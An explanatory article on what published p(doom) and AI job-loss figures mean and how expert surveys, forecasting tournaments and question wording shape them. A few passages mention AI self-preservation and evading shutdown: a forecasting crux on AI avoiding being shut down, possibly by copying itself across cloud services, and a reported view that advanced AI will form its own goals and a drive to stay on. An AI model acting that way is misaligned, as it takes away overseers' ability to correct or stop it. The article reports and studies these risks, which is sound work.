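# How the public receives probability estimates of AI catastrophe and job loss

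## What the numbers claim and how they reached the public

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers, company executives and professional forecasters often put percentages on the harm that AI may do. Some of these figures concern catastrophe, up to the death of all humans, and are informally called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Others concern work, such as the share of jobs that AI will remove. Most people see these figures in a headline, podcast clip or social media post, usually without the question that the speaker was answering.

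### Belief and frequency

"Ten percent" has two common meanings. It can be a frequency, which is the share of a group of cases in which something happened. When a leaflet warns that a drug gives 10% of patients a headache, people counted about a hundred headaches among a thousand patients who took the drug, and anyone who doubts the figure can count again. "Ten percent" can also be a subjective probability, which is a number from 0 to 100% for how strongly a person believes something will happen. A researcher who puts 10% on human extinction from AI is giving a subjective probability, because the figure doesn't come from counting cases.

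AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?*, an explainer by a group of AI safety specialists and volunteers, illustrates the idea with sport. A spectator may think that team A has a 20% chance of winning even if the two teams have never met. That belief has practical content because it makes odds of 4 to 1 against team A fair. A dollar bet on team A at those odds wins 4 dollars with probability 0.2 and loses 1 dollar with probability 0.8, so the expected gain is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0. In general, the fair odds against an event of probability p are (1 − p)/p to 1, so 10% corresponds to 9 to 1. Someone who says 10% but thinks 99 to 1 is fair believes something closer to 1%.

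Frequentists, who use the word "probability" only for frequencies, would decline to give a number for human extinction because it has never happened. One can widen the reference class, the set of comparable cases used to calculate a frequency, to include the extinctions of other species or disasters that killed very many people. AISafety.info advises caution about estimates made this way, which seems right because none of those extinct species had built a machine more capable than itself.

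People still use the numbers largely because words are even vaguer. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, answered a question about her p(doom) by calling herself an optimist. When the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, she replied, "No, no, more like 15%". Another self-described optimist might mean less than 1%, and nobody would notice the difference without the numbers.

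### The five parts of a p(doom) statement

A complete probability estimate includes the event, the deadline, the conditions assumed, whose belief it is, and how firmly they hold it. In practice, speakers leave most of this out. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list published estimates ranging from 0% to 99.9%. They warn that many of the people listed gave no timeframe, meant different things by "doom", and made different assumptions about how AI will develop.

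The choice of event makes the largest difference to an estimate. Extinction is the death of all humans. Forecasting researchers also ask about global catastrophe, usually defined as the death of more than 10% of people alive within a five-year period. Disempowerment is a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, and it need not kill anyone. Some figures refer to less clearly defined outcomes. In 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, spoke of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* set that figure beside other people's estimates of extinction. Grey and Segerie's list also mixes different events. It gives 46% for the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which was his estimate of the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future in any way within ten years of building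 powerful AI. His estimate for an AI takeover was 22%.

"Catastrophic" can also mean something much smaller than extinction. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI and judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths (about one person in 8,000) or more than $100 billion in losses, so these estimates are not probabilities of extinction.

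Isaac King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, found that people use different deadlines when they estimate the risk. Some mean the next 5 to 10 years, others mean the next 80 to 200, and the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means any time at all. A longer window raises the figure, sometimes by a lot. Someone who thought the risk was a steady 1% a year would put it at 9.6% over a decade (1 − 0.99¹⁰) and 63% over a century (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

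Many speakers also give conditional forecasts, which assume that something else happens first. King's examples are the chance that everyone dies shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) and the chance that everyone dies shortly after someone builds superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them). A less visible assumption is what people will do about the danger. The 272 experts answered once assuming business as usual and once assuming that the world adopts pragmatic safety measures. The number of risks above 10% was 18 in the first case and five in the second. People who give a p(doom) in an interview seldom say which case they have in mind. The writer Michael Nielsen has complained that people in the AI industry use the concept fatalistically, as though their own choices couldn't change the probability.

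A statement such as "people put the risk at 50%" also means little unless the reader knows which people were asked. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked 1,321 AI researchers in October 2023 for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Half of them answered 5% or less. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard University event on the same subject was asked nearly the same question beforehand and gave a median answer between 40% and 60%. The gap does not measure a difference between experts and laypeople, because the audience had chosen to come, the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and AI had advanced in the two years between the surveys.

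The hardest thing to convey about a probability estimate is how firmly it is held. Someone may give a 50% chance to a fair coin landing heads and a 50% chance to one unfamiliar team beating another. News of an injured striker would change their estimate for the match, but hardly anything would change their estimate for the coin. Estimates of AI catastrophe are more like the one for the match. According to AISafety.info, they may change with whatever the speaker is thinking about, even without new information.

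Suppose an engineer and an economist each say "10%" on the same radio programme. The engineer means a 10% chance that all humans will be dead by 2036, after accounting for what governments might do in the meantime. The economist means a 10% chance that humans will permanently lose control of the future, perhaps without any deaths, if companies build superintelligence without regulation. She thinks there is a 30% chance that companies will ever do this, and a 20% chance that such a loss of control would end in extinction. If she sees no other way for AI to kill everyone, her probability of extinction at any time is 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.006, or 0.6%. The engineer's probability is nearly 17 times as high, even though it covers only the years to 2036.

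People who expect the same outcome can also give different numbers. A reader of King's post imagined Alice, who says 90% because she expects disempowerment, and Bob, who says 5% because he is thinking of extinction. Bob expects disempowerment just as much as Alice does, but considers it an acceptable tradeoff. They disagree about whether to accept disempowerment, but their numbers make it look as if they disagree about how likely it is.

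King concludes that people worried about AI should drop the term p(doom), name the exact event when talking to people used to probabilities, and use ordinary language with everyone else. A forum post, *In partial defence of p(doom)*, argues for keeping the term as a conversational probe and gives the example of asking an employee of a leading AI company for their estimate. An answer below 1% suggests that the employee has not encountered the main arguments, while an answer of 80% means that they can go straight to discussing what the employee should do. This works when the questioner can ask a follow-up question, which a newspaper reader cannot do.

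### Median and mean

People surveyed give different answers, so whoever reports the survey must reduce them to one figure. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%. The median, the middle answer when they are sorted, is 5%. The mean, the total divided by the number of answers, is 80 ÷ 5 = 16%. If the most worried researcher had answered 92% instead, the mean would rise to 22% and the median would stay at 5%.

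Real answers about AI have this lopsided shape. Among the 1,321 researchers whom Grace and colleagues questioned, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Kauk (2026) calculated from the same data, in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A journalist can therefore truthfully write that the typical researcher puts the risk at 5%, or that researchers on average put it at 16%. The mean suits a reader who thinks every respondent is equally likely to be right, because it gives each answer equal weight. The median limits the effect of a few careless or extreme answers. Neither shows how widely the answers varied, which is arguably the more important result.

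Even careful retellings omit some of these details. Grey and Segerie report that AI researchers gave a mean estimate of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years. The figure comes from a version of the question that Grace and colleagues gave to 655 respondents, and that version covered disempowerment as well as extinction. The median answer was again 5%.

Chatbots now give single figures too. Kauk put the 2023 survey question to 241 large language models, the systems that chatbots run on. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than that of the researchers. These answers probably reflect human writing, including published surveys, and Kauk does not treat them as beliefs. Surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources were mentioned in 18% of the models' explanations. Someone who consults a few chatbots could easily get the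 false impression that people agree on a figure near 10%.

### Numbers about jobs

Reports often mix up four kinds of job figures. The first is the chance that a particular worker loses a job within some period. The second is the share of all jobs that disappear. The third is the unemployment rate, which is the share of people working or looking for work who have no job. The fourth is exposure, which is the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or assist with. The last three are shares of something statisticians can count, unlike a probability of extinction. None of the four converts directly into the others. If AI could help with half the tasks in every occupation, exposure would be 50%, but job losses might still be zero. If 10 workers in 100 lose their jobs, and eight find new ones while two keep looking, unemployment rises by two percentage points.

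### History of the term

The expression p(doom) began among people who already argued in probabilities. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used it first, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. In a 2010 comment there, he used the term to argue that an organisation seeking donations to save the world was a poor source for an estimate of doom. By late 2021, AI safety researchers were using it in published conversations.

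The term "p(doom)" reached a wider public in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in the field, began to warn of the dangers of AI. Hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, a sceptic about such predictions, finds it paradoxical that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed too (*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, 2026). The signatories gave no percentage, and a person could agree that the risk deserved this priority while thinking extinction quite unlikely. Percentages came from interviews, where "What's your p(doom)?" became a stock question. In December 2023 *The New York Times* described the term as a grim new metric, and the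 following year the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label after it.

Mass attention came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His posts on X drew more than 170 million views within days, by Klainerman's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed him and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Axios observed that inside an AI laboratory such a figure can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. It compared the effect outside to hearing Boeing's head of safety announce just before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Hubinger was stating a degree of belief, without the test flights and accident records that an aircraft engineer would have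 to support such an estimate.

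## How structured expert estimates differ from offhand guesses

An offhand estimate is a number that someone gives in an interview, talk or post, without a defined question or a recorded method. Most of the percentages that have reached the public are offhand. Researchers who want a more rigorous estimate use structured elicitation, in which they ask chosen people defined questions using a fixed procedure, record their reasons and combine the answers by a rule.

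### Where the well-known figures come from

Geoffrey Hinton explained in a question-and-answer session in June 2024 that he thought the existential threat was above 50%, but lowered his estimate to 10 to 20% to account for people who think the risk is smaller. Both figures now circulate. The website If Anyone Builds It quotes the higher one in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. ZME Science reports that Hinton answered "10% to 20%" on BBC Radio 4 when asked about a potential AI apocalypse. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) gives the same range as the chance of human extinction within three decades.

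Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, told an investment summit in Riyadh in October 2024 that there was a 10 to 20% chance that AI "goes bad", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*. According to a March 2024 headline, he said there could be a 20% chance that AI destroys humanity, but AI could go bad in many less severe ways.

Dario Amodei gave his 25% estimate on stage in Washington in September 2025. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), the interviewer asked for his p(doom), and Amodei said he really hated the term before answering. He gave the other 75% to things going really, really well, which leaves no probability for a middling outcome. This suggests that he was expressing a general feeling more than assigning a probability to each possible outcome.

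The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, are at opposite ends of the range. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) lists Yampolskiy at 99% and LeCun at effectively zero, citing a post on X by each. Yampolskiy's post, from March 2024, gives 99.999999%, which lowers humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe from one in 100 to one in 100 million. Three months later he gave the podcaster Lex Fridman a figure of 99.9% for the next hundred years. LeCun's post, from December 2023, put the probability below 1%. By April 2024 he put it below 0.01%, which he considered less likely than an asteroid wiping us out.

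The table adds two researchers at Google DeepMind whose interviewers asked unusually specific questions.

| Person | Figure | Event | Deadline | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% (own view above 50%) | "Existential threat"; extinction in later reports | Three decades in later reports | Question-and-answer session, June 2024; BBC Radio 4 |
| Elon Musk | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | None | Investment summit, October 2024 |
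| Dario Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | Axios summit, September 2025 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% to 99.999999% | Doom, undefined in the post; extinction on the podcast | None in the post; 100 years on the podcast | Post on X, March 2024; podcast, June 2024 |
| Yann LeCun | Below 1%, later below 0.01% | Doom, undefined in the post; AI wiping out humanity later | None | Post on X, December 2023; press report, April 2024 |
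| Victoria Krakovna | About 20% | Her own death from AI | 2100 | Interview, 2023 |
| Shane Legg | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | Written interview, 2011 |

Nobody can rank these people by how likely they think extinction is. Amodei's 25% is higher than Musk's 20%, but Amodei may think extinction is less likely than Musk does if his 25% also covers a lasting dictatorship. Krakovna's figure covers her own death, which AI could cause without killing everyone else, and she said it came off the top of her head. Only the extremes can be compared safely, because Yampolskiy and LeCun would disagree under any reasonable choice of event or deadline.

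An offhand number can still have an argument behind it. Yoshua Bengio based his 2023 estimate of 20% partly on a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level capabilities within a decade, and a more than 50% chance that AI or humans would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Those two multiply to more than 25%, so he must have made a further allowance that he did not state.

If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, opposes asking for a single probability and favors several, each assuming a different response from society. Someone may give a high figure because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, or because they think it could but won't. Interviewers rarely have time to ask for several estimates, but researchers can do so in a questionnaire.

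### The steps of a structured elicitation

The organisers first define the question precisely enough that people who disagree about AI would still agree on whether the event had happened. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about "existential catastrophe" in 2023, it defined a collapse from which humanity never recovers as a world economy below $1 trillion a year, or a population below one million, lasting at least a million years.

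Organisers then choose the participants. Specialists know the technology, but many have never had their predictions scored. Superforecasters, who have a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, may know little about AI. Organisers therefore often recruit both and report the two groups separately. All participants receive the same background material, such as past frequencies and the main arguments on each side, so that their estimates don't differ merely because someone missed a well-known fact. The material can also influence their estimates, which is a reason to publish it.

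Each participant in a structured exercise gives a first answer in private, because people who hear a confident or senior colleague speak first tend to move towards that colleague's number. Participants also write down their reasons before they see other people's answers, discuss them and revise their own. Organisers can use these reasons to tell whether two people who both said 5% were imagining the same event, and whether someone who moved from 5% to 2% had heard a good argument or had misread the question the first time.

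Finally, the organisers combine the answers, preferably by a rule they chose beforehand. The mean can be several times the median, so if they chose between them after seeing the answers, they could pick whichever figure they wanted to report.

### Delphi

The best-known procedure for gathering structured expert estimates is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed in the 1950s. Experts answer anonymously over several rounds. After each round they see the group's answers and reasons, and can revise their own. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous expert to sway the group by reputation, and the repeated rounds clear up disagreements that come only from misunderstood definitions.

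*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a three-round Delphi survey of 272 experts, held in late 2025. For each risk, the experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, and the organisers averaged the results. AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, had the highest average severity. The panel gave it a 21.5% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if current practices continue, with a 95% confidence interval from 16.9% to 26.4%. The interval describes how precisely the survey measured the average opinion of such experts, so the true risk could lie far outside it if they share a mistake.

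The organisers warn that small changes in their severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line. A million deaths and a lasting authoritarian takeover both count as catastrophic on the scale, though they may not be equally severe. Experts who found financial losses easiest to estimate may have based their answers mostly on the $100 billion threshold.

### Cooke's classical method

Delphi studies usually give every expert the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed an alternative, the classical method, which weights experts by how well they answer test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts do not.

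For each test question, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low value, a 50% chance that it lies below the middle value and a 5% chance that it lies above the high value. These values form four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers across the test questions. An expert whose results come close to this is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often things happen.

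Suppose there are 20 test questions. A perfectly calibrated expert would have 1, 9, 9 and 1 true answers in the four ranges. An overconfident expert sets the low and high values too close together and gets 5, 5, 5 and 5. Cooke measures the mismatch by adding up s × ln(s/p) over the ranges, where s is the share of true answers that fell in a range and p is the share that should have. For the overconfident expert, the sum is 2 × 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.05) + 2 × 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.45) = 0.51, and multiplying it by twice the number of questions gives 20.4. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a result at least this bad by luck, which is about 0.00014 here (from a chi-squared table with three degrees of freedom). A perfect result scores 1.

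A well-calibrated expert can still give ranges too wide to be useful. Cooke therefore multiplies the calibration score by an information score, which rises as the ranges narrow. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the organisers rescale the remaining products to add up to 1. If two experts have weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and put a risk at 2% and 20% respectively, the combined estimate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%, compared with 11% under equal weights.

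Good test questions are hard to find for AI catastrophe because they should resemble the question that matters, and there are no past human extinctions to ask about. Organisers could test people on next year's AI benchmark scores or cybercrime losses, but skill at predicting those may not carry over to judging whether everyone will die.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest tournament on existential risks from June to October 2022. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes questions on AI, nuclear weapons and biological risks, along with dozens of shorter-range questions. The 169 participants were experts and superforecasters in roughly equal numbers. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the experts were meant to bring knowledge and the superforecasters skill at prediction, and that together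 they should converge on good estimates.

The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage the organisers mixed the teams, and in the fourth each team read another team's reasoning before giving final answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* says that the tournament rewarded accurate forecasts and written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

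Nobody can yet score forecasts about 2100, so the organisers also paid participants for correctly predicting each other's answers, to learn whether this skill is an early sign of reliable long-range judgement. The participants who were best at it gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source of risk. This is weak evidence for the lower figures, because predicting other people's answers is a different skill from predicting events.

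| Event by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe (more than 10% of people die within five years) from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Human extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The organisers found that the two groups disagreed most about AI when the gap was measured in percentage points. As a ratio, the gap on extinction from AI (about 8 to 1) was only slightly larger than the gap on extinction from nuclear war (about 7 to 1). People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for nuclear and biological risks. Much of the disagreement may therefore have been about how easily any catastrophe could kill everyone.

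Readers who see only one of these columns get a distorted picture. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for example, cites the tournament for a chance of roughly 3%, which it attributes to "forecasters", and omits the superforecasters' 0.38%. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, was more careful in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, where he said that even 1% and 6% seem very big and raised doubts about how to elicit such forecasts. There has been little research on very small probabilities, and members of the public gave vastly lower answers when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages.

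Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months, despite hopes that they would converge. They would find this puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence methodically, but think it more likely that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since nobody would soon embarrass them by showing that they were wrong about 2100. They note in support that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. That pattern would also appear if those people expected the danger to arrive late. Karger and colleagues also found that the worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else was, which is harder to explain away.

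Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gave more practical explanations. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, often waited more than a week for feedback, and had forgotten the details by the time it came. This participant's dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Another participant doubted that written comments posted at different times could change minds on something so complicated, and had wanted to set up calls.

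### Eight weeks with 22 people

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a more intensive format called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. The concerned participants were specialists referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do the most good and has long treated AI as a major danger. Over eight weeks, the participants read, wrote and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

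The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Little of this small change came from the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed the change to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

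The participants also searched for cruxes, which are questions that will be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change people's estimates for 2100. In the Forecasting Research Institute's example of a fairly informative crux, a concerned participant starts at 25% and thinks the crux event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates average to the starting 25% (0.20 × 6.2 + 0.80 × 29.7 = 25). Unlike giving an offhand number, writing down beliefs in this way commits a person in advance to what would change their mind.

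The best shared crux was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, would find before 2030 that AI could operate autonomously and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair's estimates only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Although the question was carefully written, one reader couldn't tell whether an AI would satisfy it by copying itself across ordinary cloud services or would have to break into secured computing clusters, which is much harder.

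The groups' estimates were much closer when the organisers asked about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% that AI would have severe negative effects, and the concerned participants gave 40%. This was partly because the period was longer and partly because the event was broader. It now included the loss of half the human population and a fall in people's average rating of their own well-being below 4 out of 10. The result shows that many people who give 0.12% for this century still worry about AI. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

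Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. They disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

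### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

A single exercise captures opinion at one moment, and opinion about AI changes quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year project according to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of experts (including computer scientists, economists and technologists), superforecasters and members of the public.

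The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe, defined as in the tournament. The estimates were conditional on how far AI progresses by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

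| AI-caused global catastrophe (experts' median) | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

These answers avoid one of the worst ambiguities of p(doom), because everyone assumes the same pace of progress. To get an overall probability, a reader also has to estimate how likely each scenario is. Someone who accepted both figures for 2100 and considered only these two scenarios would get 4% if they gave the rapid one a 25% chance (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2), and 8% if they gave it a 75% chance. A newspaper could honestly report either 2% or 10% from the same table, but it would mislead readers if it didn't say which scenario the figure assumes.

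The same experts put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if progress is rapid. The experts in the tournament four years earlier said 20%, with no scenario attached. The two figures can be compared because they use the same definition of catastrophe, but they came from different people, and the difference does not show that the risk has fallen.

The panel gave far higher probabilities to a smaller AI-driven event, defined as one that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put this at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. In the tournament, superforecasters had been less worried than experts about AI, but here they gave a higher probability. The public's lower figure doesn't fit the idea that ordinary people simply exaggerate the dangers of AI. Experts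 and superforecasters both saw an even chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2035. They most often expected it to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

One Wave 9 question shows why the exact wording of a forecast matters. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count, although most people would call it a restriction, because the question covered only initial release and both models were already out.

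Repeated surveys create a record that outsiders can check. The median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to rise from nearly $21 billion in 2025 to $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow, and to $31 billion if it is rapid. These forecasts can soon be compared with the real figure. An earlier wave asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median answers of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Outsiders can also catch mistakes in a public record, as when a reader's criticism led the institute to correct its wording of one LEAP result.

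### Why experts disagree

Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in AI to find the beliefs behind estimates of AI risk. Their answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents see AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can switch off if it misbehaves. Others think advanced AI will be more like an uncontrollable agent and will develop a drive to preserve itself. People in the first cluster tended to say that others overstate the catastrophic risks, and they wanted powerful AI sooner. Even so, 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though a person can agree with that and still have a p(doom) of 1%.

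Many respondents did not know the ideas that the arguments for high risk depend on. One is instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21% knew it fairly well or well. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that people overstate the risks. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

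The evidence for this explanation is thin. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23² = 0.053). Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article, and their views hardly changed. The adversarial collaboration is stronger evidence against the explanation, because its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, could explain the opposing case well, and still finished with an estimate of 0.12%.

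### Who takes part and who is right

A careful procedure can't correct for the people who never join. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten replied. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single Cambridge fellowship programme that Field also belonged to. In the tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suspected that experts willing to spend months debating the end of the world are unusually open to strange ideas, which would push their estimates up. Nobody has tested this, but the possibility is a good reason not to describe the 3% as the opinion of experts in general.

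The choice of forecasters matters too. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, once gave a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, assuming no earlier catastrophe. The superforecasters' 0.38% is for human extinction, which a takeover need not cause, so part of the gap comes from the different definitions. The rest is disagreement between two groups with good claims to forecasting skill, and no group's record has settled it so far. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions from the tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, which gives no reason to prefer the experts' 3% to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

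## How the wording of a question changes the number

People can give very different probabilities for the same event depending on how they are asked to answer. The most extreme case comes from a public survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its 2022 tournament.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The institute asked 912 college graduates to give the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage. The median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the tournament's superforecasters (1% and 0.38%) and its experts (6% and 3%), so educated members of the public seemed to hold much the same views as people who had studied the subject for months.

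In a follow-up survey, the Forecasting Research Institute showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The respondents then estimated the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "1-in-X".

| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Ratio |
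|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction from AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The AI estimate in the first survey is 6,000 times the lifetime risk of death by lightning (0.02 × 300,000), and the estimate in the second is a hundredth of the lightning risk. But the median for AI changed little relative to the median for all causes, from two-fifths of it in the first survey to half in the second. People may be fairly consistent in how they rank AI among the threats to humanity while having very little sense of how likely any of those threats is.

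The institute changed both the answer format and the list of examples between the surveys, and either change could explain the drop. People mostly see percentages used for events that could easily go either way, such as elections, and "1 in X" used for lotteries. A 0.1% chance sounds small and a 1 in 1,000 chance sounds large, although they are equal. Someone who wants to say "possible but extremely unlikely" could therefore write 1% on one form and 1 in 10 million on the other. The examples may also have lowered the answers through anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, because several of them were tiny.

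An experiment could separate the effect of the answer format from the effect of the examples by randomly assigning new respondents to four groups. Two groups would give percentages and two would complete "1 in X". In each pair, one group would first see rare events and the other would see familiar ones, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6). Each person would answer only once, so that no earlier answer could act as an anchor. Suppose that after familiar examples, the median was 2% in the percentage group and 0.2% in the "1 in X" group, and that after rare examples, the median in the percentage group was 0.02%. Rare examples would then lower answers by a factor of 100, and the "1 in X" format would lower them by a factor of 10. If the two effects simply multiplied, the fourth group's median would be 0.002%. A much lower median would mean that each effect strengthens the other.

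Some of the drop may be unrelated to either change. In 2017 the researcher Spencer Greenberg asked online samples of Americans about the chance of human extinction within 50 years. Two samples of more than 200 people each saw the same wording, but their medians were 1% and 0.00001%, a 100,000-fold difference. When most people have never thought about a question, even the median of a few hundred answers can vary widely from sample to sample.

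The result raises doubt about the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, since both groups also answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff, speaking personally, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, which had not spent much time on this aspect of the wording. The staff member expected tournament participants to be less affected than the public, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. A critic accepted this but pointed out that an effect far smaller than the public's could still greatly reduce both estimates. If the "1 in X" version lowered the experts' median by a factor of 10,000 and the superforecasters' by a factor of 1,000, the medians would fall to about 1 in 330,000 and 1 in 260,000, close to the lifetime risk of death by lightning.

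In *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, the Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023) announced plans to study the problem. They noted that people usually treat a very small probability as zero but exaggerate it once asked to think about it, so asking may inflate the answer. One method they proposed was to name a known risk, such as being struck by lightning, and ask only whether the risk in question is higher or lower. A reader suggested first asking for a rough range, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrowing it.

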